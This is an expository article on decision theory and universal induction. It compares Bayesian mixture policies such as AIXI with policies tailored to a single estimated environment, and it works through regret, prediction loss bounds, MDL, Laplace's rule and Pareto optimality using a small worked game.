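# Mixture policies and specialised policies when the environment is unknown

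## Two ways to act in an unknown environment

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions one after another and receives observations and rewards in return. If the agent knows the rules by which its environment responds, it can calculate how to act well, though the calculation may be long. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, gives blackjack as an example of this case and driving a car in the real world as an example of having to act without knowing the rules.

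An agent that doesn't know its environment can choose a policy in two broad ways. It can give a weight to every environment it considers possible and look for the policy that does best on the weighted average. Or it can pick one environment as its best estimate and follow the policy made for that one, much as an engineer measures a machine, writes down a model of it and designs the controller for the model. The first approach is Bayesian. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an extreme example because its weighted average includes every environment that a computer program could describe. Which approach earns more reward depends on conditions that require some formal definitions to state.

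### Environments, policies and value

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r (a number, usually between 0 and 1). The record of all actions and percepts so far is the history h. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, treat the two sides of this exchange as near mirror images. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, and a policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each next action:

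ν(e | h, a)  and  π(a | h)

The setting is general because both rules may use the whole history. Much of reinforcement learning deals with Markov decision processes, in which the next observation depends only on the last observation and the action just taken. In a general environment, it may depend on any earlier observation or action. An action can have consequences a thousand steps later, and there may be no reward until the end, as in chess.

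Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every possible history (one multiplies the two rules, step by step), and so they also fix how much reward to expect. That expectation is the value of the policy in the environment:

V(π, ν) = expected total of r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ when π acts in ν

Here m is the agent's lifetime. For an agent without a fixed lifetime, the sum could grow forever, so theorists usually multiply later rewards by ever smaller discount factors. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that account for nearly all of the remaining discount weight.

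For example, suppose a game lasts ten steps and has four actions: Left, Right, Safe and Look. In environment A, Left gives a reward of 1 per step and Right gives 0. In environment B, these rewards are swapped. Safe gives 0.6 in both. Look gives 0, but lets the agent observe whether it is in A or B. The agent sees its rewards only after the game ends, so it cannot identify the environment by trying Left. Always playing Left has value 10 in A and 0 in B, while always playing Safe has value 6 in both.

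### The mixture and its policy

An agent that does not know its environment starts with an environment class, the finite or countable set of environments it considers possible. It assigns each environment ν in the class a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, and the weights sum to at most one. Hutter interprets w(ν) as the prior degree of belief that ν is the true environment. The true environment is usually written μ, and both Hutter and Leike et al. assume that it is in the class.

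The mixture ξ is the weighted average of the whole class. If ν(h) stands for the probability that ν gives to the percepts in a history, taking the actions in it as given, then

ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h), summed over the class

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, point out that this formula picks out a single environment. The mixture is a rule for producing percepts like any other, and an agent can plan against it in the same way. As percepts come in, the weights shift by Bayes' rule:

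w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

An environment gains weight if it gave a high probability to what happened, and its weight drops permanently to zero if it gave it zero probability. The mixture's prediction of the next percept is the average of the environments' predictions under these updated weights. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses the same formula for the simpler problem of predicting a sequence without taking actions. In the game with equal weights on A and B, the weights stay at one half each after any number of Safe moves, but a single Look changes one weight to 1 and the other to 0.

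The mixture averages whole environments, meaning whole courses of events, rather than the rewards for each action. With equal weights, there is a one-half chance that Left always gives a reward and Right never does, and a one-half chance of the reverse. The agent therefore has something to find out, and one can calculate how much reward it gives up to do so. If the mixture averaged the rewards instead, Left and Right would each give 0.5 a step and Safe would give 0.6, so Look would be pointless and the best plan would be to choose Safe throughout.

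The mixture policy is the policy with the highest value in the mixture, that is, the π that maximises V(π, ξ). Many authors call it the Bayes-optimal policy. What this maximum means follows from an identity that Hutter derives directly from the definition of value:

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

A policy's value in the mixture is therefore the average of its values in the separate environments, weighted by the agent's prior. The mixture policy is the policy that maximises this average.

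To find the best policy, one works backwards from the last step. There the agent would take the action with the highest expected reward, given the weights it would then have. One step earlier, it would take the action with the highest expected reward over both steps, averaged over the percepts it might receive in between, and so on back to the first step. Because the calculation runs through future histories, it accounts for what the agent will learn, so the agent needs no separate instruction to explore. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AIXI, which favours an action that reduces uncertainty if the information is likely to raise later reward, and stops exploring once it is certain enough.

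### Policies for a single environment

A specialised policy is tailored to one environment. The best of them is the informed policy, the π that maximises V(π, μ) in the true environment. No agent in this predicament can follow it except by luck, since it takes the very knowledge that the agent lacks. Its use is as a yardstick. The regret of a policy is what it loses against the informed one:

R(π, μ) = max V(π′, μ) − V(π, μ), with the maximum over all policies π′

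Regret is never negative. It depends on both the policy and the environment, so the same policy can have no regret in one environment in the class and a great deal in another.

An agent that doesn't know its environment can follow an estimate-based policy. It picks one environment ν̂ based on the evidence so far and acts as if ν̂ were the true one, by following the policy π that maximises V(π, ν̂). A natural choice for ν̂ is the environment with the greatest current weight w(ν | h). The agent can also estimate ν̂ by counting, as in a policy Hutter builds for Markov decision processes. There, the agent first acts at random for a while and counts how often each action led from each state to each other state. From then on, it treats those frequencies as the true probabilities and follows the policy that is optimal for them.

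Posterior sampling is a cousin of this, also known as Thompson sampling, after the author who proposed it in 1933 for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The agent does not take the likeliest environment. It draws one at random:

draw ρ with probability w(ρ | h), then follow the π that maximises V(π, ρ)

In the version that Leike and colleagues study, the agent follows the sampled environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, then samples again using the updated weights. It occasionally samples an unlikely environment, so it tries things that a fixed best estimate would never lead it to try. But at any time it acts on a single environment, as an estimate-based policy does.

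### What tailoring gains and what it costs

Hutter wrote in his 2002 paper that if an estimate is closer to the true environment than the mixture is, a policy based on that estimate will outperform the mixture policy there, because it is more tailored to that environment. He added that it will probably do worse in other environments. The comparison between mixtures and estimates depends on how far each of these claims holds, and the ten-step game illustrates both with numbers.

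With equal weights on A and B, an agent that looks first gives up one step's reward, then earns 9 over the remaining nine steps because it knows the environment. If it plays Safe first, it earns 0.6, and the best it can do with the nine steps left is to look and then earn 8, for a total of 8.6. Playing Left or Right first earns an expected 0.5 and gives no information, for a total of 8.5. The mixture policy is therefore to look at once, then play Left in A and Right in B, which earns 9 in either environment.

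| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average at equal weights | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture policy (look first) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Tailored to A (always Left) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Tailored to B (always Right) | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Always Safe | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Posterior sampling | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The policy tailored to A scores 1 more than the mixture policy when A is true and 9 less when B is true. The advantage of 1 comes from skipping the look, which lowers the mixture policy's score by 1. When B is true, the tailored policy's wrong assumption lowers its score at every step of the game.

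Posterior sampling comes out worst on average of everything except the two tailored policies, with which it ties. The agent draws A or B with equal chance and plays Left or Right accordingly, and since it sees no rewards along the way, a second draw would be no better informed than the first. It never looks. The same is true of any policy that comes from planning inside A alone or inside B alone: to an agent that takes its environment as known, Look is a step without pay. The action that makes the mixture policy so good in this game has value only to an agent that plans with its own uncertainty in view. (The game is built to bring this out, of course. Where ordinary play reveals the environment anyway, the difference shrinks.)

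The mixture policy's behaviour also depends on the agent's weights. Let p be the weight on A. Looking first earns 9 whatever p is, while playing Left throughout earns 10p on average, so the mixture policy plays Left at every step once p is above 0.9. At p = 0.95 the agent expects to earn 9.5 and behaves exactly like an agent that assumed A. If it is in fact in B, it earns nothing, for a regret of 10. The threshold depends on the length of the game. Over m steps, looking gives up one step's reward, so the agent skips it only when p is above 1 − 1/m, which is 0.99 for a hundred steps. In a two-step game with equal weights, looking earns 1 and playing Safe throughout earns 1.2, so the mixture policy plays Safe.

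Hutter's remark always holds when the estimate is exactly right, because the agent then follows the informed policy, and no policy does better in the true environment. When the estimate is only closer to the truth than the mixture is, the remark is a rule of thumb. Hutter makes it informally on the way to a theorem, without saying how to measure closeness, and the game has a counterexample under one standard measure.

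Suppose that A is true and that the agent's estimate is a third environment, C. In C, Look always shows "A", so it gives the agent no information. A coin tossed before the game decides which side pays, Left with probability 0.55 and Right with probability 0.45. Whatever the agent does in A, C assigns its observations and rewards a probability of at least 0.55. The equal-weight mixture of A and B assigns them only 0.5 once the agent tries anything besides Safe. C is therefore closer to A than the mixture is in KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another generates the data. Yet the best policy in C is to choose Safe throughout, because this earns 6 and the best alternative earns 5.5 on average. That policy also earns 6 in A, where the mixture policy earns 9. An estimate can thus predict better overall and still be wrong about which policy earns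 more.

The "probably" in the second half of the remark is necessary because a tailored policy may happen to suit several environments at once. Hutter proves the weaker but more precise claim that the mixture policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one.

### The universal mixture and AIXI

In the game, the agent starts with a list of the two possible environments. An agent without such a list needs the widest possible class of environments, and weights that do not presuppose which one is the true environment. Hutter observes that allowing literally all environments leads at best to negative results. He therefore assumes only that the environment has some structure a program could capture, and uses the class of all computable environments. Strictly, these are the lower semicomputable environments,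 whose probabilities a program can approximate from below without being able to determine the remaining error.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more credence. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines it first for strings of symbols: K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run any program, print x. A string of a million ones has a very short program. A typical random string of the same length has none much shorter than the string itself. The complexity K(ν) of an environment is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it, and the prior weight is

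w(ν) proportional to 2^(−K(ν))

Each additional bit of program halves the weight, so an environment that takes 100 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 110. The formula has a physical interpretation that goes back to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. If a universal machine reads its program from a series of fair coin flips, the chance that the flips spell out a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). Li and Teng note that when no complete program is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−K(ν)) over the class cannot exceed one, so the weights can be rescaled to sum to exactly one. A different universal machine would give different complexities, but the differences are bounded by a constant that does not depend on the environment.

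The mixture over this class with these weights is the universal mixture, and AIXI is the mixture policy for it. In the description in Hutter's 2003 article, AIXI considers all programs that could be the environment and keeps those that would have produced exactly the percepts seen so far in response to the actions taken so far. It weights each remaining program by 2 to the minus its length. For every policy that fits the history, it then adds up the weighted future reward that the policy would collect from each of these programs, and it takes the next action of the policy with the highest total. This is the same procedure we used to solve the game of Left and Right, with an infinite list of environments instead of two.

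Because the class is so wide, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent. But AIXI is impossible to run, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly. One can only approximate it from above, by finding shorter and shorter programs. Hutter therefore constructs a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l that run within time t. Its computation time is of the order of t · 2^l, so it doubles with every extra bit of allowed length.

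Even AIXI, the ideal version, has the property shown in the small game. According to Genewein and colleagues, it maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, but it does not achieve the highest reward in each individual one. For example, an agent made for chess starts with the rules, which AIXI has to work out from its wins and losses.

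## Prediction alone: the cost of using a mixture instead of the right model

In the game of Left and Right, the agent had to give up a step's reward to find out which environment it was in. A forecaster gets this kind of information just by watching. It sees a sequence of symbols one at a time and, before each one, gives a probability for every symbol that could come next. Its forecasts don't affect the sequence, so it has nothing to explore and can do no damage. We can therefore measure, in isolation, how much worse its forecasts are because it doesn't know the right model.

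Without actions, an environment is a probability distribution over sequences, or a model for short. A forecaster is also such a distribution, because multiplying its successive forecasts gives a probability for the whole sequence (Ryabko, 2019, *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*).

The usual score for such forecasts is log loss, which is log(1/p) when the forecaster gave probability p to the symbol that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a quarter gives 2 bits and certainty gives 0. If the forecaster gave the symbol probability zero, the loss is infinite. The probability ν(x) that a model ν gives to a sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gives to each symbol in turn, so the losses on the symbols add up to log(1/ν(x)).

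### The log(1/w) bound

The mixture gives a sequence x the probability ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x). No term of this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) · ν(x), for every model ν in the class

Taking the logarithm of both sides and reversing the signs gives

log(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log(1/ν(x)) + log(1/w(ν))

The left side is the mixture's total loss, and the first term on the right is the total loss of ν. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of any member of its class by at most log(1/w), where w is that member's prior weight. The proof uses no assumption about where the sequence came from or how long it is. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the inequality in this form and let an adversary choose the sequence.

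If a mixture gives 1,024 models equal weights of 1/1,024, it loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them over the whole sequence, however long the sequence is. Ten bits is also the amount of information needed to identify one model out of 1,024, so the mixture's extra loss is never more than the number of bits it would take to specify which model to use.

The mixture sometimes loses as much as the limit allows. Suppose each of the 1,024 models predicts a different string of ten bits with certainty. Whichever model is right, at each step half of the models not yet ruled out predict a 0 and half predict a 1. The mixture therefore gives each symbol probability one half and loses one bit at each of the ten steps, after which all its weight is on the right model. If instead 512 of the models predict the whole sequence perfectly, their combined weight is one half and the mixture loses only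 1 bit.

Since ξ(x) is an average, it cannot exceed the largest ν(x), so on any given sequence some member of the class does at least as well as the mixture. A forecaster that happened to pick that member at the start would save up to 10 bits, but it could lose much more by picking another. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten and the forecaster has chosen the fair-coin model, it loses an extra 0.53 bits per flip on average. The extra loss reaches 10 bits after about 19 flips and keeps growing with further flips.

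### From log loss to squared error

A small extra log loss suggests that the mixture's forecasts are close to the true probabilities. Proving this requires assuming that some member μ of the class generates the sequence. Poland and Hutter (2005) give the argument in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*. Ray Solomonoff found the result for the universal mixture in 1978.

At a single step, let μ(a) and ξ(a) be the true probability and the mixture's forecast for symbol a, given the past. The squared error is never larger than the KL divergence:

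Σ (μ(a) − ξ(a))² ≤ Σ μ(a) · ln(μ(a)/ξ(a)), summed over the symbols a

The logarithm here is natural. For a fair coin and a forecast of 0.4 for heads, the left side is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 and the right side is about 0.0204.

Now add up the right-hand sides over all steps, taking the expectation under μ. Each is the mixture's expected extra log loss at that step, so the total is the expected extra log loss on the whole sequence, which the first inequality limits to ln(1/w(μ)). Hence

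expected total squared error, over infinitely many steps ≤ ln(1/w(μ))

For 1,024 equally weighted models, the total is at most 6.93 (10 bits in natural units). Because the infinite sum of errors is finite, the errors must shrink to zero, so the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Poland and Hutter also conclude that the expected number of steps at which a forecast is off by more than ε is at most ln(1/w)/ε². With 1,024 models and ε = 0.1, this bound is 693 steps over all time. The proof doesn't assume independence, so the symbols may depend on the entire past in any way.

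The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. If two models agree for a million steps and then make different predictions, a mixture of the two forecasts perfectly for those million steps and makes its first error on the next one.

### The bound for the universal mixture

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) takes the weight of the true source μ in the universal mixture to be exactly 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the source's shortest program. The extra log loss is then at most K(μ) bits, and the expected total squared error is at most K(μ) · ln 2. If a program of 1,000 bits describes the true source, the expected total squared error is at most about 693.

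Whether an extra loss of 1,000 bits is small depends on how much data there is. On a binary sequence, a forecaster that always assigns probability one half to each symbol loses one bit per symbol, so it meets the same bound over the first 1,000 symbols without learning anything. Over a million symbols, an extra loss of 1,000 bits averages a thousandth of a bit per symbol.

The constant can be very large for a specialised model that draws on a lot of background knowledge. A good weather model might take many millions of bits to write out, and the universal mixture could do worse than it by that many bits. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this by giving the mixture access to whatever information its builder already has, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web, which they call the information vantage point. Programs can read from it, so a short program can fetch a long model, which gives that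 model more weight in the mixture.

Their main theorem gives a finer bound than program length. On any data, the universal mixture's extra log loss against a rival predictor is at most the information about those data that the rival's program contains and the vantage point lacks, plus a constant that depends only on the reference computer. They measure this information as the number of bits of log loss the mixture would save if it could also read the rival's program. A rival's program may be infinitely long because it contains infinitely many random digits, but if those digits are unrelated to the data, they add almost nothing to the bound. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program, even a randomised one, can reliably produce such information, so a designer who wants to beat the mixture by a wide margin has to know something about the data that the mixture was not given.

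They give a second bound for when a computable source generates the data. The mixture's expected total loss then exceeds that of any predictor, computable or not, by at most the complexity of the source relative to the vantage point, again up to a constant. This is closer to Solomonoff's original result, but they consider it the weaker guarantee in practice. A builder's information limits which rival predictors anyone could write, but it doesn't limit the complexity of the source, which may be high.

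The mixture also has to keep its weights from one task to the next if it is to incur the cost only once. Suppose it has seen a long run of zeros. If it treats the next symbol as a continuation, its probability for a 1 falls towards zero as the run grows. If it starts afresh with the old data merely available for reference, that probability stays above a fixed positive level. Restarting gives a separate guarantee for every task, but the bound on the total loss grows with the number of tasks. (These guarantees do not automatically hold for programs that only approximate the universal mixture.)

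### Predicting from one selected model

An estimate-based forecaster selects one model and predicts from that. The best-studied rule for doing so is the minimum description length principle, or MDL. It selects the model that minimises

log(1/w(ν)) + log(1/ν(x))

The first term is the number of bits needed to name the model, and the second is the number needed to encode the data using that model. Minimising their sum is equivalent to maximising w(ν) · ν(x), so MDL in this sense picks the model with the greatest current weight. Poland and Hutter observe that, at an abstract level, much of machine learning follows this pattern. For example, a practitioner fits a neural network with a complexity penalty, then predicts from that network alone.

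Poland and Hutter study two versions of MDL prediction. Static MDL selects the best model for the data so far and uses its forecast. For each possible next symbol, dynamic MDL finds the best model for the data extended by that symbol, then makes the forecasts proportional to the resulting scores. If the true model is in the class, the forecasts of both versions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. They differ from the mixture in total error, which Poland and Hutter bound by 1/w + ln(1/w) for dynamic MDL and 21/w for static MDL, whereas the mixture's bound is ln(1/w).

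One of their simple examples shows that a bound of order 1/w is sometimes the best possible. The true model predicts an endless string of ones. Each of the other models predicts ones up to a certain step and zeros after that. If there are 1,024 models, the 1,023 false ones switch to zeros one at a time, one at each of the first 1,023 steps.

At the first step, 1,023 models predict a 1 and one predicts a 0. The mixture adds up their weights and gives the 0 a probability of 1/1,024. Dynamic MDL uses only the best model for each outcome. These two models have equal weight, so it gives each outcome a probability of one half. At the next step, the model that predicted a 0 has been ruled out, but another predicts a 0, so dynamic MDL again assigns one half to each outcome. This happens for 1,023 steps, with a squared error of 1/2 each time.

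Static MDL has to choose among models that are exactly tied, and it may pick the true one by luck and make no errors. But if the weights very slightly favour models that switch early, static MDL selects the model that is about to switch at every step. It then wrongly predicts a 0 with certainty 1,023 times in a row.

| Forecaster (1,024 equally weighted models) | Bound on total squared error | Total in the switching example |
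|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Dynamic MDL | 1,031 | 511.5 |
| Static MDL | 21,504 | 0 to 2,046, depending on ties |

The mixture's extra log loss in this example is exactly 10 bits. Most of it comes late, because each remaining switcher carries a larger share of the weight as the others drop out. At step 1,023, only one switcher and the true model remain, so the mixture assigns probability one half to a 0. This is its worst forecast of the sequence, and it makes no errors afterwards.

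Under log loss, a selected model can fail even sooner. Poland and Hutter consider a class of two equally weighted coins, one fair and one that always gives 0, where the fair coin is the true one. If the first symbol is a 0, static MDL selects the always-0 coin because it gives that symbol a higher probability. The selected coin then assigns probability zero to a 1, whose true probability is one half, so the expected log loss is infinite. If the sequence begins 0, 1, the mixture gives it a probability of 1/8, while the fair coin gives it 1/4. The mixture's extra loss is therefore 1 bit, and it remains 1 bit because the second symbol rules out the always-0 coin.

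These examples are worst cases, and Poland and Hutter say that the selected model often does better in practice. They construct a class of coins in which the true coin is fair and the others have biases of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching one half. With 1,024 such coins, the selected model's squared error in the probability of heads adds up to at least 12, while the mixture's total is at most 3.5. Yet the selected model's error after n tosses shrinks in proportion to 1/n almost from the start and stays small for a very long time, which they call tolerable in practice. In the switching example, by contrast, the error remains large for a thousand steps. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, they cite proofs that the error is generally this mild, provided that the weights fall off quickly enough along the list of models. Whether something similar holds for data with memory was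 an open question when they wrote.

Selecting the wrong model does not always matter much either. Suppose that the true source gives only zeros and has a weight of 1/8, while a rival with the remaining weight gives a 1 at step t with probability 2^(−t). The rival's initial weight is so much larger that MDL always selects it, but its forecasts approach the truth within a few steps. The main advantage of static MDL is that it runs only one model after the selection, whereas a mixture has to keep running every model with appreciable weight.

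### Laplace's rule and plug-in estimates

Many models have a parameter that can take any value in a range, such as the bias θ of a coin. The estimate-based approach is to plug in the observed frequency. After k ones in n symbols, the forecast for another 1 is k/n. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a different forecast:

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

Ryabko notes that Laplace's rule is a mixture. It averages over all possible biases with a uniform prior. To see this, take a sequence with k ones and n − k zeros, to which a coin of bias θ gives the probability θ^k · (1 − θ)^(n−k). The average of this over all θ between 0 and 1 is

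k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

The forecast for a 1 is the value for the present sequence with a 1 added, divided by the value without it. This simplifies to (k + 1)/(n + 2).

On any sequence of n flips, the loss of Laplace's rule exceeds that of the best coin in hindsight by at most log(n + 1). The log(1/w) bound does not apply directly, because a uniform prior gives no single bias positive weight, but the formula above gives this one. The average equals 1/(n + 1) divided by the number of ways to order the k ones and n − k zeros. Any one coin gives all these orders the same probability, and together they cannot exceed 1, so no coin can give the sequence more than n + 1 times the probability that Laplace's rule gives it. For 1,000 flips, this bound is just under 10 bits.

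*The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) gives a general version for classes of this sort. It replaces the weight of the true model with the combined weight of all models close to it in KL divergence, and adds a small term for the remaining distance. For a fair coin flipped a million times, the biases between 0.499 and 0.501 have a combined weight of 0.002, which contributes 9 bits, and their distance from the truth adds at most 3 more. The expected extra loss is below 12 bits. For coins whose bias is not close to 0 or 1, it grows like half of log n.

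The plug-in estimate has no such guarantee. After a single 0, it gives the next 1 a probability of zero, and the loss is infinite if a 1 comes. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. If the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, the frequency gives no chance at all that it will fail to rise tomorrow, and his rule gives about one in 1.8 million. (As Ryabko remarks, the assumption that sunrises are independent events is obviously wrong, and people still use models of that kind all the time.)

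Once both outcomes have occurred many times, it hardly matters which forecast is used. After n flips the two never differ by more than 1/(n + 2), and after 300 ones in 1,000 flips they are 0.3000 and 0.3004. Large differences in log loss arise only while some possible outcome is still rare or absent from the data. Adding one to each count before computing the frequency removes the problem, and the corrected estimate then equals the forecast from Laplace's mixture.

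### Ryabko's theorem: a good mixture for any class

The bounds so far compare a mixture with the members of its own class. They do not show whether a forecaster that is not an average of models could do better across the class. They also help little when the class is too large for any list of models to come close to covering it, such as the class of sequences whose distribution changes abruptly at arbitrary times. No forecaster can predict when the next change will come, so even the best one keeps making errors.

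Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, proves that mixtures are good enough in every such case. Take any set of models whatever, with no assumptions about its structure, and any predictor ρ. Then there is a mixture over countably many members of the set such that, for every model μ in the set and every length n,

expected loss of the mixture ≤ expected loss of ρ + 8 log n + lower-order terms

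The losses are total log losses when μ generates the data. At a million symbols, 8 log n is about 160 bits, or less than 0.0002 bits per symbol. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) proved an earlier version of the result, which concerned only the average loss in the limit. It did not rule out that every mixture does badly at any length that occurs in practice.

The proof works by choosing a few members of the set to represent all the others. Fix a length n, and consider the sequences to which a model gives about 2^j times the probability that ρ gives them. Ryabko picks models one at a time, always taking the one whose sequences of this kind add the most probability under ρ to what earlier picks have covered. The total probability under ρ is 1, so after m picks the next can add at most 1/m. Roughly 2^j picks, times a power of n, therefore cover nearly everything. The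 last of them gets a weight of roughly 2^(−j), again up to a power of n. This weight cancels the factor of 2^j by which the model's probability exceeds ρ's, so the mixture's probability is within a power of n of ρ's. That power is n^8, and its logarithm is the 8 log n in the theorem.

The result matters because earlier work had cast doubt on mixtures over large classes. Ryabko cites results by David Freedman and Persi Diaconis showing that many priors, in some sense most, lead to forecasts that never converge to the truth. According to the theorem, at least one prior always works nearly as well as any other forecaster could. The search for a good forecaster can therefore be limited to mixtures, with an added loss that grows only with log n.

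But it gives no method for finding that prior. The construction starts from ρ, so one would already need a good predictor to build the mixture that matches it. It also searches the entire set of models, which may be uncountable, at every length. Ryabko says a general method for constructing the prior is perhaps the most important step still missing. He also proves that no constant could replace the 8 log n in general, because for some sets and predictors the extra loss of every mixture grows without limit, though possibly very slowly. The theorem also requires the source to belong to the set. He shows elsewhere that without this condition, every mixture over a set can do far worse than some other predictor.

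### From forecasts to decisions

Forecasts are usually wanted for the sake of some decision, such as whether to take an umbrella. Poland and Hutter show how the bounds carry over when the decision has no influence on the data. At each step, the forecaster makes whichever prediction has the lowest expected loss according to its forecast, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. Let L be the expected total loss of a forecaster that knows the true model μ. For binary sequences, the mixture's expected extra loss is then at most

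2 ln(1/w) + 2 √(L · ln(1/w))

With 1,024 equally weighted models and a loss of 1 for each wrong prediction, the mixture makes at most about 14 mistakes if the informed forecaster makes none. If the informed forecaster makes 10,000 mistakes, the mixture makes at most about 540 more. The corresponding bound for static MDL has 21/w in place of ln(1/w), and its second term is multiplied by a further √2. In the switching example with the slightly tilted weights, static MDL actually makes 1,023 mistakes, while the mixture makes one.

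Unlike the bound on log loss, this one holds only in expectation, with μ generating the data. Ebtekar and colleagues explain why no such bound can hold on every sequence. An adversary can make every prediction wrong by choosing each bit to be the opposite of what the forecaster predicts, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. Under log loss the forecaster can limit its loss by stating a probability near one half, but it can't do this when it has to predict a 0 or a 1. No program could compute the sequence that defeats the universal mixture in this way, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that it would ever arise naturally.

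## What the mixture policy is guaranteed to earn

An agent may never take the actions that would correct its weights, so the bounds on a forecaster's losses do not carry over to it. Hutter instead derives guarantees about reward from the values of policies. Most of his proofs are only a few lines long because they use the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is an average.

### Values in a mixture

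As stated earlier,

V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

A policy's value is the sum, over all possible histories, of each history's total reward multiplied by its probability. The mixture's probability for a history is the weighted average of the member environments' probabilities, so the policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the members. Hutter calls this the linearity of the value. The value is the same as if one environment were drawn at random before the first step, each with probability w(ν), and the policy then played there.

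The best attainable value behaves differently. Write V*(ν) for the highest value that any policy reaches in ν. Then

V*(ξ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · V*(ν)

The left side is the mixture policy's average over the class. The right side is the average for an agent that learns the result of the lottery before its first step and so can always follow the informed policy. In each environment the mixture policy earns at most as much as the informed policy, so its average can't be higher. This property is called convexity, and Hutter loosely interprets it to mean that a mixture can never increase performance.

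In the ten-step game with weight p on A, the best value in the mixture is the largest of 9 (look first), 10p (always Left) and 10(1 − p) (always Right). As p goes from 0 to 1, this value falls from 10 to 9, stays at 9 between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and rises back to 10. The informed policies average 10 at every p, so not knowing the environment reduces the average by 1 in this middle range and by less outside it, such as 0.5 at p = 0.95.

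The gap is also the mixture policy's average regret. For any policy π, linearity gives

Σ w(ν) · R(π, ν) = Σ w(ν) · V*(ν) − V(π, ξ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so maximising value in the mixture means minimising average regret, and no policy has a smaller average regret than the mixture policy. The remaining proofs all use this result.

### Pareto optimality and the price of a gain

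The mixture policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. If such a policy existed, the weighted sum of its differences from the mixture policy would be positive, because every weight is positive. It would then have a higher value in the mixture than the mixture policy, which by definition has the highest. The proof works for any class, but it needs every weight to be positive. An agent that gave an environment zero weight could throw away reward there without lowering its weighted average.

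In the four-action game, posterior sampling and always playing Safe are not Pareto optimal, because looking first earns more in both environments. Always playing Left is Pareto optimal, because no other policy earns 10 in A. So a Pareto optimal policy can lose everything in one of the two environments.

Hutter regards the property as a necessary condition for an optimal agent and no more than that. In practice, he points out, people might gladly accept a small loss in a few environments for a large gain in many others, and Pareto optimality doesn't exclude a rival that offers this trade. He therefore proves a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality, which holds for any rival policy:

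Σ w(ν) · (V(mixture policy, ν) − V(rival, ν)) ≥ 0

This is the definition of the mixture policy again, written with linearity. It means that a rival's weighted gains never exceed its weighted losses. If the rival gains in only one environment η and loses in only one environment λ, then

gain in η ≤ (w(λ) / w(η)) · loss in λ

The ratio of the weights determines how much a policy can gain in A for a given loss in B, compared with looking first. Always playing Left gains 1 in A and loses 9 in B. At equal weights, a loss of 9 would allow a gain of up to 9, so the specialised policy's gain is far below the limit. At weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, the limit is 2.25. At 0.9 and 0.1, it is exactly 1, and the two policies tie.

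When the weight on A is above 0.9, the two policies swap roles. At weights of 0.95 on A and 0.05 on B, the mixture policy plays Left throughout, and the rival policy of looking first loses 1 in A and gains 9 in B. The theorem now limits that gain to 19. Someone who thinks B is much more likely than one in twenty would call this agent reckless, and the theorem does not protect against that, because its exchange rate comes from the agent's own weights.

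Under the universal prior, an environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its shortest program. A rival policy that earns one unit of reward less than AIXI in one environment can earn at most 1/1,024 of a unit more in an environment whose program is ten bits shorter, but up to 1,024 units more in one whose program is ten bits longer. So the theorem allows specialised policies to beat AIXI by a wide margin in complicated environments while giving up only a little in simple ones.

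### Every policy is Pareto optimal in a large enough class

Pareto optimality rules out policies only when the class of environments is small. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that repeats the same action forever.

The policy of always playing Safe shows how this happens. If the class contains only A and B, looking first earns more than it in both environments. But the class could also include an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent's first action is Safe, and 0 at every step otherwise. Always playing Safe earns 10 there, and looking first earns nothing.

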